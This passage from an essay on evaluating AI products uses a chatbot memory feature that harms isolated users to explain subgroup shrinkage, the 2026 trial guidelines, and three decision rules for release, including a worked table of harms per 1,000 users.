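Shrinkage reduces the risk of acting on a fluke without treating a non-significant difference as zero. On these assumptions, the probability that memory harms isolated users is still about 76%. But two groups are too few to estimate τ reliably, so the evaluator has to take it from earlier research or try several values. With τ at 2, the shrunken estimate would be only about +0.3.

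The method also assumes that the evaluator had no reason to expect a particular group's effect to be above or below the average. If earlier trials had found that memory harms isolated people, shrinking their result towards the average for all users could hide a danger. The evaluator should then shrink their result towards the earlier results for isolated people instead.

### What the 2026 guidelines ask for

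*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people, and several of them deal with populations. Researchers should say whom they want to draw conclusions about, including those people's expertise and experience with AI, and report how closely the participants match them. Words such as "users" or "workers" are too vague. Researchers should also state where their findings should not be applied.

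Under the guidelines, researchers should choose subgroups in advance, test for interactions instead of testing each subgroup separately, and distinguish planned comparisons from exploratory ones. They should measure skill and experience with AI before random assignment, since these factors are the most likely to change AI's effect. The guidelines include the rule of thumb that detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to detect a main effect. Researchers whose trial is too small for subgroup comparisons should say so.

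For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. In the memory example, this would raise the sample needed to show harm to isolated users from 9,300 to about 15,800 per arm. The stricter threshold reduces the risk of false claims, but if a company also waited for it before protecting anyone, isolated users would remain at risk in the meantime. The guidelines partly address this by recommending that researchers report all important harms in each arm, whether or not they are statistically significant.

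They also give a template for stating a result. It covers the population, the type of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the alternative and the period. If the trial with 9,300 users per arm found the rates in the example, the company could write: "Among adults who were isolated at the start, giving them a chatbot with memory caused an estimated 20 more harms per 1,000 over a year (95% interval 6 to 34) than giving them the same chatbot without memory. We have not tested teenagers."

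The company could fill in every part of the template for all adults together and truthfully report an estimated effect of zero, and readers would not learn that the effects in different groups were opposite. The guidelines on subgroups are therefore necessary as well, but they are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them leads to better research.

### Three rules for deciding

Suppose the company now knows that memory causes 20 more harms per 1,000 isolated users and 5 fewer per 1,000 other users. It still needs a rule for deciding who gets memory. It could minimise average harm for the expected mix of users, refuse to make any group worse off, or limit memory to the groups it helps. The table gives the change in harms per 1,000 users, compared with releasing memory to nobody.

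| Isolated share | Release to everyone | Only to non-isolated users, perfect screening | Only to non-isolated users, imperfect screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.5 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −4.0 | −2.4 |
| 50% | +7.5 | −2.5 | +0.8 |

**Minimising average harm.** If the company can only release memory to everyone or to nobody, this rule favours release when fewer than 20% of users are isolated. The rule resembles Dupré's view that whether something is a cause depends on its average effect in a stated population. It assumes that preventing a harm to one person makes up for causing an equal harm to another. If 10% of users were isolated, release would prevent a net 2,500 harms per million users, but 2,000 more isolated users would be harmed.

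When the mix is uncertain, the company can apply the rule using only the expected share of isolated users, because each extra percentage point changes the average effect by the same amount. If the share is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the expected share is 30% and releasing memory adds an average of 2.5 harms per 1,000 users, so the company should withhold it. If the company could find out the share first, it would release memory at 10% and withhold it at 50%. This would prevent an average of 1.25 harms per 1,000 users compared with withholding it in both cases.

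The rule of **making no group worse off** blocks a general release whatever the mix of users, because memory harms isolated users. It resembles contextual unanimity, especially Skyrms' version, in which a cause must act in one direction in at least one context and in the opposite direction in none. Extreme caution about the mix leads to the same decision. If the share of isolated users could be anything from 0% to 100%, we can be sure that a general release won't raise average harm only if it harms no group.

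Withholding memory harms the people it would have protected. If only 1% of users were isolated, 4,750 more people per million would come to harm if the company withheld memory from everyone. The rule's result also depends on how finely the company divides its users, because almost any feature will harm some group if the groups are narrow enough.

Sampling error can also make a feature appear harmful in a group that it protects. If any apparent harm in a group blocks a release, the company will block most features that protect ten groups equally, as in the example at the start of this section. If only statistically significant harm counts, harm to small groups will rarely block a release. The company could instead set a limit on extra harm in advance and require evidence that each group's effect is below it, although for small groups this again takes a large sample.

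**Limiting memory to the groups it helps**, with perfect screening, does better than a general release at every share in the table and makes neither group worse off. This resembles Eells' practice of dividing a population until a cause acts in one direction within each part. Teng and Lin's algorithm uses a similar idea. It treats a group as uniform if everyone in it should receive the same treatment, and otherwise tries to divide the group.

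The company can follow the rule only if it knows who is isolated. The last column of the table shows the results if screening catches 70% of isolated users and wrongly excludes 10% of the others. Limited release then reduces harm only if fewer than about 43% of users are isolated. At 50%, it does more harm than withholding memory from everyone. Screening also has drawbacks that the table omits. The company has to collect sensitive information, people may give false answers to get memory, and isolated users lose whatever else they liked about it.

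Companies apply a version of this rule when they let only vetted security professionals use an AI model's full hacking abilities and make the public version refuse hacking requests. The harm there falls mainly on other people, so asking users whether they accept the risk can't replace screening them. With memory, the isolated users bear the risk themselves, so the company could warn them and leave the feature off by default. That excludes no one, but the people who turn memory on may be those it harms most.

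All of the rules allow the company to act before it has a statistically significant result. After the small trial, the best estimate for isolated users was about +6 per 1,000, under the assumptions used for shrinkage. The company can leave memory off for these users while it runs a larger trial, if doing so has few drawbacks and is easy to reverse. It would need stronger evidence to withdraw memory permanently from everyone, because people whom memory seems to protect would lose it too.
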